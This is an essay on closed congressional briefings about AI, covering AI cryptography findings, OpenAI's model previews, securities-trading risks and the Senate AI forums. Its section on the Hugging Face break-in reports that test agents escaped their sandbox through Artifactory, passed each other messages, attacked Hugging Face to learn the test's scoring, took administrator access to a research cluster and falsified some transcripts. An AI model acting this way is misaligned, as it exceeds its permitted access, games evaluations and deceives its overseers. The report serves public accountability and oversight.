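Voters had no way to decide between Jacobs's account and Blumenthal's, but some of the answer came out in court when TikTok sued. The government acknowledged that it lacked specific intelligence showing that China had made the company manipulate what Americans saw. It argued instead from what China could do and from the data the app collected on Americans. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law using only the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed. The government's concession fits Jacobs's description fairly well. It also suggests that the public had been able to see more of the real argument than people might have assumed from a closed briefing. It doesn't show that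 the 352 were wrong, since a threat can justify a law before anyone carries it out.

The TikTok case also had a safeguard that the Mythos case lacked. Every House member could attend the March 12 briefing, so skeptics could hear it themselves and remain unpersuaded. Warner and Cotton are the only senators known to have heard about the Mythos test from Rudd. Unless others heard privately, their 98 colleagues had no independent basis for disputing Warner's sentence. Deferring to him was reasonable, given his position and his source, but they would have depended on him just as much if he had misheard.

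### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Members who attend a classified briefing may still be unable to judge what they hear. On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney and the heads of the CIA and the NSA told a handful of congressional leaders about a secret program under which the NSA collected Americans' communications without ordinary court warrants. Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Cheney a handwritten letter that day. He described himself as "neither a technician nor an attorney" and wrote that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities."

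Rockefeller kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. He released it in December 2005, after The New York Times had revealed the program. Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the committee, accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness" and said senators have considerable power over the executive branch.

Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed for another briefing, demanded the legal opinions or fought over money in the classified part of the budget. But those powers are of little use to a senator who doesn't know what is wrong with a program, and the main problem with this one was legal. According to an unclassified 2009 report by five inspectors general, the Justice Department had let a single lawyer in its Office of Legal Counsel write the program's early justifications. When other lawyers in that office later gained access, they found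 serious flaws in his work. President Bush changed the program in March 2004, after senior officials had prepared to resign over it. A lawyer working for Rockefeller might have spotted the same flaws in 2003, but none was allowed to review the program.

To assess the Mythos test, senators needed technical help more than legal help. An aide who had run red-team exercises would have asked Rudd where the model started, how many systems it faced and what a human team had managed. Press accounts don't mention whether Warner or Cotton had such an aide with them. Either senator could at least copy Rockefeller's other precaution and write down, on the day of the briefing, what officials had told him and what he could not assess. Rockefeller's letter had no effect while it stayed sealed, but it later gave the public a dated record that did not depend on anyone's memory.

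### Who knew about the cryptography findings

Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. In the second half of 2026, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google warned the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations had been going on since the summer and stayed secret for months.

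The public first heard of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected the security of some systems now in use. It told the operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

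Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later, when quite a few other people already knew something about the matter. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

| Who learned | When | How | Account |
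|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | From the summer of 2026 | Private talks with the developers | VandeHei |
| Technology companies, including Cloudflare | By December 2 | Private briefings | Political Wire |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By December 3 | Classified channels from its US partner | Martin |
| The public | December 2 to 5 | NSA notice, then the joint statement, with no algorithm named | Sabin, Anthropic |
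| Congress | Not known | No briefing on public record | None |

The entry for the companies comes from Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026), which quotes Axios. The British entry comes from Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

Neither VandeHei nor the joint statement mentions Congress, and no member has said publicly that anyone told them about the findings before December 2. Warner, Cotton and their House counterparts may still have had a briefing that they cannot mention. Federal law requires the executive branch to keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. A company's mathematical discovery is not an intelligence activity, but whatever the NSA then did with it might be. Based on the public evidence, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which helps run and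 protect websites, learned of the findings before most legislators did.

This matters because legislators were writing AI bills that week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals for a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. One, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. VandeHei reported that the NSA was already examining unreleased models, and occasionally slowing them, more than the public knew. If the sponsors had not heard about this, they were designing a government testing system without knowing what the existing one had just found. The only intelligence briefing that Hashim and colleagues mention was scheduled for the House the following week, on Nvidia's chips reaching China.

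### Acting on a warning without seeing the evidence

The warning had practical results even though nobody published the weaknesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the NSA's call to upgrade on the day it was made. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA also told operators to inventory their public-key algorithms, identify equipment they can't update and move web services to a newer security protocol.

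Operators could act without the details because the remedy was already public. The government had been issuing post-quantum standards since 2024, and a presidential order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline for adopting them from 2035 to 2030. An engineer who doubted the NSA's secret evidence still had good reasons to upgrade, since spies can copy encrypted data now and read it once they have the means. Believing the warning mainly changed when the engineer would do the work. A member who doubted the TikTok evidence was in a different position, because if the secret case was weak, the bill would do serious harm to one company and its users with little justification.

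The effect of the discoveries themselves is harder to judge. New purchases for national security systems had to use quantum-resistant methods from January 1 anyway, so some version of the advice was probably due. VandeHei reported, however, that it came sooner than the companies had expected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had heard about the discovery through classified channels, did not change its own timetable. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat.

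The developers' new deadline is better evidence than any of these statements, because moving a large company's encryption migration forward by years is expensive and firms don't usually do it just for appearances. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, read the deadline similarly. Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026) quotes him as saying the companies were "absolutely signaling urgency in their own migration plans", while repeating that the threat was not immediate.

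Withholding the details also did some damage. US agencies wrote that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", which did not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets, and they warned of a significant threat in the same statement. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He was in the same position as Warner but disclosed even less. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people online filled with rumors that widely used encryption had already been broken. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says markets were rattled too.

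Specialist reporters also struggled to interpret the NSA's advice. Otto's first story presented it as a response to papers Anthropic had published on November 30 about a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. Whitehouse corrected that impression the next day, and the joint statement confirmed that the findings were unrelated. Without the correction, some readers might have concluded that the post-quantum methods were the vulnerable ones and put off the upgrade the NSA wanted.

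Those published papers are a useful comparison because they came from one of the same companies in the same week. Independent cryptographers could read them, and quickly concluded that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. For the unpublished weaknesses, the public has only the statements of two companies and two governments. These statements agree, and the two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for the claims. But the British agency got its information from the American one, and the companies settled their wording in consultation with the US government, so the four accounts are not fully independent.

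The companies had good reason to keep the attack itself secret, because publishing it would help anyone who had kept stolen data, and defenders can upgrade without it. They had a weaker case for withholding their exact discovery timelines. A rival state might learn something from the dates about how hard the work was, but people outside the government could also use them to check the claim that both companies reported the weaknesses promptly, which is currently supported only by the companies' own statement.

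VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of research, partly because officials feared that China could steal the results, but he could not establish that all the laboratories had complied. The joint statement also omits this request. It argues against slowing such work, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that adversaries would make similar discoveries regardless. Goldwasser may well be right, but a legislator deciding whether to restrict the research would want to know that the government had already tried to stop it, and whether the companies complied.

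## OpenAI's previews of unreleased models

Since early 2023, OpenAI has often used private sessions in Washington to show officials products before customers can use them. These previews are more ordinary than the briefings in which Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about their cryptography findings because they had discovered something dangerous. The previews have gone on long enough to compare what OpenAI showed with what it was asking the government for, and with what came out later.

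### From GPT-4 to deep research

Early in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed GPT-4 to several members of Congress before its release on March 14. Two of them, Don Beyer of Virginia and Ted Lieu of California, told The New York Times that Altman had said GPT-4 would have better security controls than earlier models. They had to take his word for it until the release, when anyone with a subscription could test the controls. People soon found ways around them.

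That May, Altman demonstrated ChatGPT at a dinner for about 60 House members. The next day he asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Critics pointed out that licensing could also keep out smaller competitors.

The preview of January 30, 2025 caused more excitement than it deserved. Eleven days earlier, the press had reported that Altman would hold a closed-door briefing for US officials and that "Ph.D.-level super-agents" might be coming. People on social media speculated that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Altman denied this and told people to "cut your expectations 100x". On the day of the preview, Axios still wrote that he would "unveil new tech to D.C. power players".

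The new technology was deep research, a tool that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with sources. OpenAI released it to paying customers three days later, so the secrecy did the public little harm. But until then outsiders could not check the rumor, and the head of OpenAI was trying hardest to play it down, even though it made his company look good.

By March 2025, OpenAI wanted something different from Washington. It proposed that companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government get protection from some state AI laws. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

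The previews became more frequent in 2026. In April OpenAI briefed several congressional committees in a single week, while also working to get its cyber models to federal agencies. Altman was scheduled to meet the leaders of both parties in the House, the Senate's top Democrat and Bernie Sanders on June 3, according to Semafor. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was urging lawmakers to reject mandatory approvals and fund testing at the Commerce Department instead. Later that month OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for the government and, at officials' request, released it first to a small group of partners. The company said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026).

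### Altman's visit in July 2026

On July 21, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week on a new family of models. He expected "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

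The visit also came just before August 1, the deadline President Trump's June order had set for the administration to finish designing its voluntary review of new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, Semafor reported. The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), citing Axios, said that Altman would push for speedy approval and planned to discuss the solution of an 80-year-old geometry problem and teams of agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) doing office work.

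Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, on July 29. He was also due to see Mark Warner, whose spokesperson would not give the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). It is unclear from press accounts whether Altman demonstrated a model for the senators or only described one. He told reporters he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with the senators but it was not the focus (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*).

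He was fairly open with reporters about some other things. Asked whether OpenAI's agents might have hacked further systems, he answered, "I mean there could be, yeah", according to Kanchwala's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI researchers had helped shape a public letter asking for tools to slow AI development if it starts to escape human control.

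### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skill on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their usual refusals reduced. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents found flaws in Artifactory, the software that supplied them with code packages, and used the software to reach the internet and leave each other messages. From July 9 to 13 they attacked Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

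By July 29, a senator relying on public sources would have had a 23-page report from Hugging Face and much less from OpenAI, which had updated its original disclosure (OpenAI, 2026) with seven bullet points. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) listed what was still missing, including when OpenAI had realized that its own models were the attackers.

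OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. METR, which evaluates AI models, published another the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

| Matter | Public by July 29 | Added in August |
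|---|---|---|
| Scale | 17,600 actions, with no count of agents from OpenAI | About 1,200 agents on a shared message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Beginning | July 9 | First message on May 12, first unintended internet access on May 26 |
| Warning signs | Signs of an escape on the weekend of July 18, according to Reuters | An OpenAI team saw messages and internet access in late May; the company opened a security incident on July 5, then resumed testing |
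| OpenAI's own systems | Agents moved through its research environment | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on July 19 |
| Purpose | To steal test solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Concealment | Nothing from OpenAI | Agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated |

Altman could not have told senators all of this on July 29, because METR's team arrived at OpenAI that evening and had not yet counted the agents. He probably could have told them about the research cluster, because OpenAI had begun responding to that intrusion ten days earlier. It is harder to say what he knew about the warning signs in May. One team had seen them, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

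OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true but easy to misread, because the alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, so a careful reader would not have been badly misled, but including the dates would have made the order of events obvious.

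On July 28 OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. This was helpful to know, and it contradicted The Next Web's report that the model Altman was bringing to Washington did the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, had taken part. OpenAI did not say in the update how closely the new models resembled the internal prototype that led the attack. By early September it had designated its next model, Astra, as the first to reach its "critical" level for cyber capability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). If the company already expected that rating in July, senators needed to hear about it more than they needed to hear about office work.

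METR's investigation gave outsiders far more information than a private meeting could, because its team read message logs and more than a thousand transcripts and published its findings. But OpenAI controlled much of the process. It limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the events of May and the takeover of the research cluster. It could also redact non-public information, though METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

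### Evidence about motive

OpenAI published its policy requests two weeks before Altman's Senate meetings. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asked for federal testing centered on CAISI, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. He also wanted states to pass matching laws until Congress set a national standard. The preview could easily be seen as a sales pitch for these requests, especially since many of the officials Altman was meeting would help decide on them.

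The dates alone don't prove that. Trump's order set the August 1 deadline, which gave Altman a reason to visit even without the breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed it the next day, so Lehane's announcement seems more likely to have coincided with the disclosure by chance than to have been an attempt to draw attention away from it. A company that lobbies all year will also have some request pending whenever it previews a model.

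Altman's previews accompanied a call for licensing in 2023 and opposition to mandatory approvals in 2026. The previews continued even though his position on government permission nearly reversed, so OpenAI must find them useful for more than promoting a particular rule. They probably earn goodwill and access, which help with any request. Narrow self-interest also doesn't explain the whole July list. For example, incident reporting would presumably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended two days before Lehane published, apparently without the company's knowledge.

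The evidence of motive would be stronger if what OpenAI showed matched what it wanted, such as alarming results when it sought rules and impressive ones when it sought speed. The July visit partly fits that pattern, because Altman wanted quick approval and spent little time on the hack. But the senators may have steered the conversation, and a single visit can't establish a pattern. Slides or notes from several visits would help show whether there was one.

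### The letters of August 2026

Two days after Altman met the senators, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked him for a briefing on the breach. In their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they expressed concern that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened.

On August 10, other House members asked for answers in writing. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led one letter to OpenAI and another to Anthropic about its models' break-ins. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter, and 22 of them also signed the Anthropic one. The OpenAI letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) contained 23 questions and a request that the company release its logs publicly. One question concerned the preview directly, namely whether the forthcoming models belonged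 to the same family as those in the breach and shared the capabilities that had caused it. In a third letter, 19 signers asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the chief executives under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

Written questions have an advantage over a meeting because anyone can compare them with the answers. OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline, and pointed to its own publications, METR's report and other companies' technical reports, but it did not release the logs. Casar (2026) listed nine matters he considered unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests. He also noted that the reply named no government agency with which OpenAI had shared information about the incident. In July, Altman had mentioned "a lot of meetings" about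 the hack, which leaves open whether any were with the government.

Casar could publicize these gaps but not make OpenAI fill them, because Republicans controlled the House and its hearing schedule. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more leverage as chair of a Senate subcommittee. In September he opened an investigation with 16 questions, a request for internal documents and an October 1 deadline, Axios reported. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report.

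Hawley's inquiry also raised the legal risk, because a deliberate lie in answer to his questions could be a crime under Section 1001. The statute probably does not cover the same lie in a courtesy meeting with a senator or in a reply to Casar, who was not writing on behalf of a committee.

### Trading on what a preview reveals

News about an unreleased model can be worth money to anyone who hears it early. Claims Journal reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, investors sold technology stocks because they doubted that American spending on AI would pay off. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly then, but a senator who learned that OpenAI's next model could replace a popular software product could have sold shares in that product's maker before other investors found out.

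Members of Congress and their staff who see a preview are subject to the Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012, or STOCK Act, which confirms that insider trading law covers them and that they owe a duty of trust to Congress, the government and the public. They may not trade on material, nonpublic information obtained through their position. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Because they do not owe this duty to the company giving the briefing, it can cover trades in a different company's shares. A vague promise of interesting capabilities is probably not material, but a release date or a failed safety test might be.

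The act does not stop members from owning shares in companies they oversee. It requires them to report most trades above $1,000 within 45 days, and the usual fee for a late report is $200. A member could therefore trade the day after a preview, and the public might not find out until the model had been on sale for a month.

The best-known test of the act followed another closed briefing. On January 24, 2020, health officials privately briefed senators on the new coronavirus. Stock prices began to collapse about four weeks later, and reporters found that several senators or their spouses had sold shares in the meantime. Richard Burr, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, had sold between $628,000 and $1.72 million in stock on February 13. Burr said he had relied only on public news, particularly CNBC's reporting from Asia. Sales for Kelly Loeffler, a Georgia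 Republican, and her husband began on the day of the briefing. Loeffler said that outside advisers had made the trades without the couple's involvement.

The inquiries ended without charges. In May 2020 the Justice Department dropped its investigations of Loeffler, Jim Inhofe and Dianne Feinstein. Inhofe and Feinstein said they had not attended the briefing. The department dropped its investigation of Burr in January 2021, and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed its own two years later without taking action.

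These outcomes show how hard such a case is to prove, but they do not establish what prompted the trades. China had locked down Wuhan the day before the briefing, so any senator could plausibly say that alarming news reports were reason enough to trade. A prosecutor would have had to show what officials said privately, that it went beyond the public news, and that the senator traded because of it. The Speech or Debate Clause makes it harder to show what officials said because it restricts the use of legislative acts as evidence, and courts may count attending a briefing as a legislative act.

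AI previews would raise the same difficulty. Rumors about super-agents circulated for eleven days before the January 2025 briefing, so anyone who traded could have cited them as an innocent explanation. The July 2026 meetings would be even harder to investigate unless someone kept notes.

The problem became more direct on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic went public in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Members can now trade shares in a developer that briefs them. The NSA announced the cryptography findings on December 2, so any legislator who heard about Anthropic's part in them in the two weeks before would have had unpublished information about a listed company. There is no public evidence that any legislator heard, or that anyone traded on the information.

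Companies have little responsibility under securities rules in such cases. Regulation FD, which restricts public companies from giving favored investors early news, mainly covers disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade. A briefing for legislators generally falls outside it, though a member who owns the company's shares would be a harder case. Committees could reduce the risk by recording who attended a preview and what the company disclosed, and by asking attendees not to trade affected shares until the information is public. Investigators could then check the attendance list against members' trading reports, even if the briefing's contents had to stay secret for a while.

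## The AI Insight Forums of 2023 and the Sanders briefing of 2026

When OpenAI previews a model in Washington, the company decides what officials see, but senators can also call closed meetings and choose the speakers themselves. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, held nine such meetings between September and December 2023, with a wide mix of guests. Bernie Sanders held one in September 2026 with three speakers, all worried about AI.

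### How the forums worked

Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023, saying that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast. That summer, senators attended three closed briefings by academics, defense experts and government officials. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, the briefings were meant to make senators comfortable with AI so that it would not be a "boogeyman". Schumer then hosted the forums with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

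More than 65 senators attended the first forum. They listened to 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, but could not ask them anything. "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," Elizabeth Warren told Raw Story.

The Senate did not let reporters into the forums, so the best independent record is the *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* on the news site Tech Policy Press. Miller (2023) compiled it by collecting guest lists and interviewing attendees.

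| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Introduction | 22 | About 60 percent from well-known technology companies |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 | Eight company executives or investors, six academics |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 | Five union leaders, four from industry, three academics, three from think tanks |
| November 1 | High-impact uses | 16 | Seven from industry, three academics |
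| November 8 | Elections | 18 | Four from technology companies, two state officials |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | Two from technology companies, most others from advocacy and professional groups |
| November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Three union leaders, several news, music and film groups |
| December 6 | Long-term risk | 17 | Six from technology companies or investment firms |
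| December 6 | National security | 21 | Mostly technology and defense, with two civil liberties groups and one union |

Miller counted 108 guests across the first six forums: 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 academics.

Most senators heard a less balanced set of speakers than these totals suggest. Two-thirds of the Senate attended the first session, which technology companies dominated. The tracker lists only two senators besides the hosts at the session on long-term risk, and five at the one on national security. Many senators therefore heard the company executives but missed the academics and union leaders who came later.

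Time was also short, with two hours for 16 guests at the session on high-impact uses. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination in banking but never got another turn. Several attendees told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, spoke a good deal. A labor leader pointed out in reply that employers had used such tools to watch workers, which legislators would not have heard at a briefing arranged by Clearview.

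The forums were only partly secret. Chuck Schumer's Senate office published guests' written statements in collections such as *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and guests could describe the sessions to reporters. But the written statements show only what guests planned to say, not what senators asked or whether anyone objected.

At the session on long-term risk, Schumer asked each guest to estimate, in 30 seconds or less, the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later told Miller that several people said zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with money at stake. The answers would be useful evidence of how financial interest affects expert advice, but the Senate released no transcript. Outsiders have to rely on the account of Russell, who had publicly called for a pause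 in training the most powerful systems.

### The objection to closed doors

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected before the first forum. In a June 2023 letter to Schumer, written with the youth group Encode Justice, they argued that Congress should work "in the open". They asked him to release the materials from senators' private briefings, open future meetings to the public, and hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems.

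On November 30, 2026, as Democrats prepared to take control of the Senate, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) repeated the argument in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They wrote that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access while neither the press nor the public could assess the executives' claims, and that the secrecy contributed to the failure of the legislation that was supposed to follow.

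The organizers' main defense was that a private discussion would build agreement faster than a hearing, where senators take turns questioning witnesses for the cameras. Guests said the format let them speak more freely, and Young was surprised by how little they disagreed. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who attended the first forum, valued the chance to bring technology executives together with people affected by their products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*.

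This defense works better for the later forums than for the first, where senators could not speak and so could not perform. It also doesn't explain why the Senate kept no public transcript. Many guests freely told reporters what they had said, so confidentiality probably wasn't what made them candid. A discussion of copyright or hiring software also gives attackers nothing to exploit, unlike a demonstration of a hacking model.

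### Whether secrecy killed the bills

In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. It credited the forums with revealing where experts agreed and disagreed. It called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defense federal spending on AI. On elections, privacy and high-risk uses, it mostly encouraged committees to consider legislation. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that it emphasized funding and said little about guardrails.

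Bills on deceptive AI in elections, disclosure in political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data all failed to become law, although each had supporters in both parties. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. He had an interest in defending his own leadership, but the public record supports him on the election bills. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked the Senate to pass two of them by unanimous consent on July 31, 2024, and Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected on the Senate floor. The text of both bills was public, and a committee had approved them in an open meeting.

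The secrecy explanation fits the privacy bill even less well. A House committee approved a broad version by a large bipartisan margin in 2022, and it died before Schumer's first forum.

Hickok and Rotenberg argue that without public hearings, people did not understand the proposals or the need to act. They cite Pew Research Center surveys showing that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. But Pew had also found 52 percent in August 2023, a month before the first forum, so public concern was already that high when the senators began meeting. People may have known little about particular bills, but that is a narrower problem, and other committees held public hearings on AI the same week as the first forum.

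Closed briefings can also precede successful legislation, as they did with the TikTok law of 2024, so secrecy alone doesn't determine whether a bill passes. Delay seems a more plausible way for the forums to have done harm, and holding the same nine sessions in public would have taken just as long. Schumer promised legislation in "months, not days, not years", but eight months passed between the first forum and the roadmap, which then left the drafting to committees during an election year.

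The objection is much stronger as a complaint about accountability. Industry guests at the innovation and national security forums pressed for more federal money, which the roadmap emphasized. They may have persuaded the hosts, but Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought after the second forum that Schumer already saw the series as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act, a large funding law. A transcript would at least let outsiders see who proposed what and whether anyone argued against it.

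### Sanders's three speakers

On September 16, 2026, Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited senators of both parties to a one-hour private briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

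No attendance count seems to have been made public, so it is unclear whether the briefing reached skeptical senators or mainly those who already shared Sanders's fears. The speakers' public remarks gave some idea of their message. Hinton said as he left that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, HuffPost Greece). Tegmark told Fox that concern was finally breaking through in Washington and called for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

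Senator Rand Paul objected to a bill by a fellow Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, that would let the government shut down dangerous systems. An automatically generated summary on the Greek page wrongly describes him as objecting to a proposal by Hinton for off-switch legislation. Hinton told CNN that week that a "kill switch" would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He may have favored one as a stopgap, but without a record of the briefing, readers cannot tell what he recommended to senators.

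Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent to advance his bill, so Paul's objection alone stopped it. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) described Congress as gridlocked. The dispute between Kennedy and Paul was public and within one party, which is further reason to doubt that closed meetings are the main obstacle to AI legislation.

The briefing had little visible effect on the more cautious bill that a bipartisan group was negotiating. On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was nearly gone. Less than two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety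 talks* that the senators had been arguing about how far to go since before the briefing.

Sanders's own proposal moved faster, but he had announced his position before the briefing, so the experts could not have persuaded him of it. On September 3 he announced plans for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On September 23 he and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill, which would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

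### Whether critics raise the same problem

A briefing by critics alone is one-sided, as a company preview is. Sanders had a policy to promote and chose speakers whose warnings supported it, so a senator who knew little about AI could have left without hearing anyone dispute Hinton's one-year estimate. Critics also have interests. Tegmark's institute raises money and campaigns on the danger, and a scientist who has issued dramatic warnings has a reputation tied to them.

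But the critics had much less control over the facts than a company has when it describes an unreleased model. Hinton and Tegmark mostly made arguments that any computer scientist could assess, and they had made them many times in public. In April Sanders had put Tegmark on an open panel with other American and Chinese scientists, which Broadband Breakfast covered in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. All four panelists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, so that panel was one-sided too, but viewers could look up the other side.

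Cotra's part is harder to assess. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach had seen internal OpenAI records that senators had not, so Cotra may have known things the other two speakers could not. That made her the most useful of the three, but her statements were also the hardest for senators to check, and no one from OpenAI was in the room to correct mistakes.

The companies had other chances to reach senators, and Altman had met several that summer. A briefing by critics is therefore a reasonable counterweight for a senator who attends both kinds of meeting, though in separate meetings neither side has to answer the other. Economists have studied when competing experts reveal more than a single expert does.

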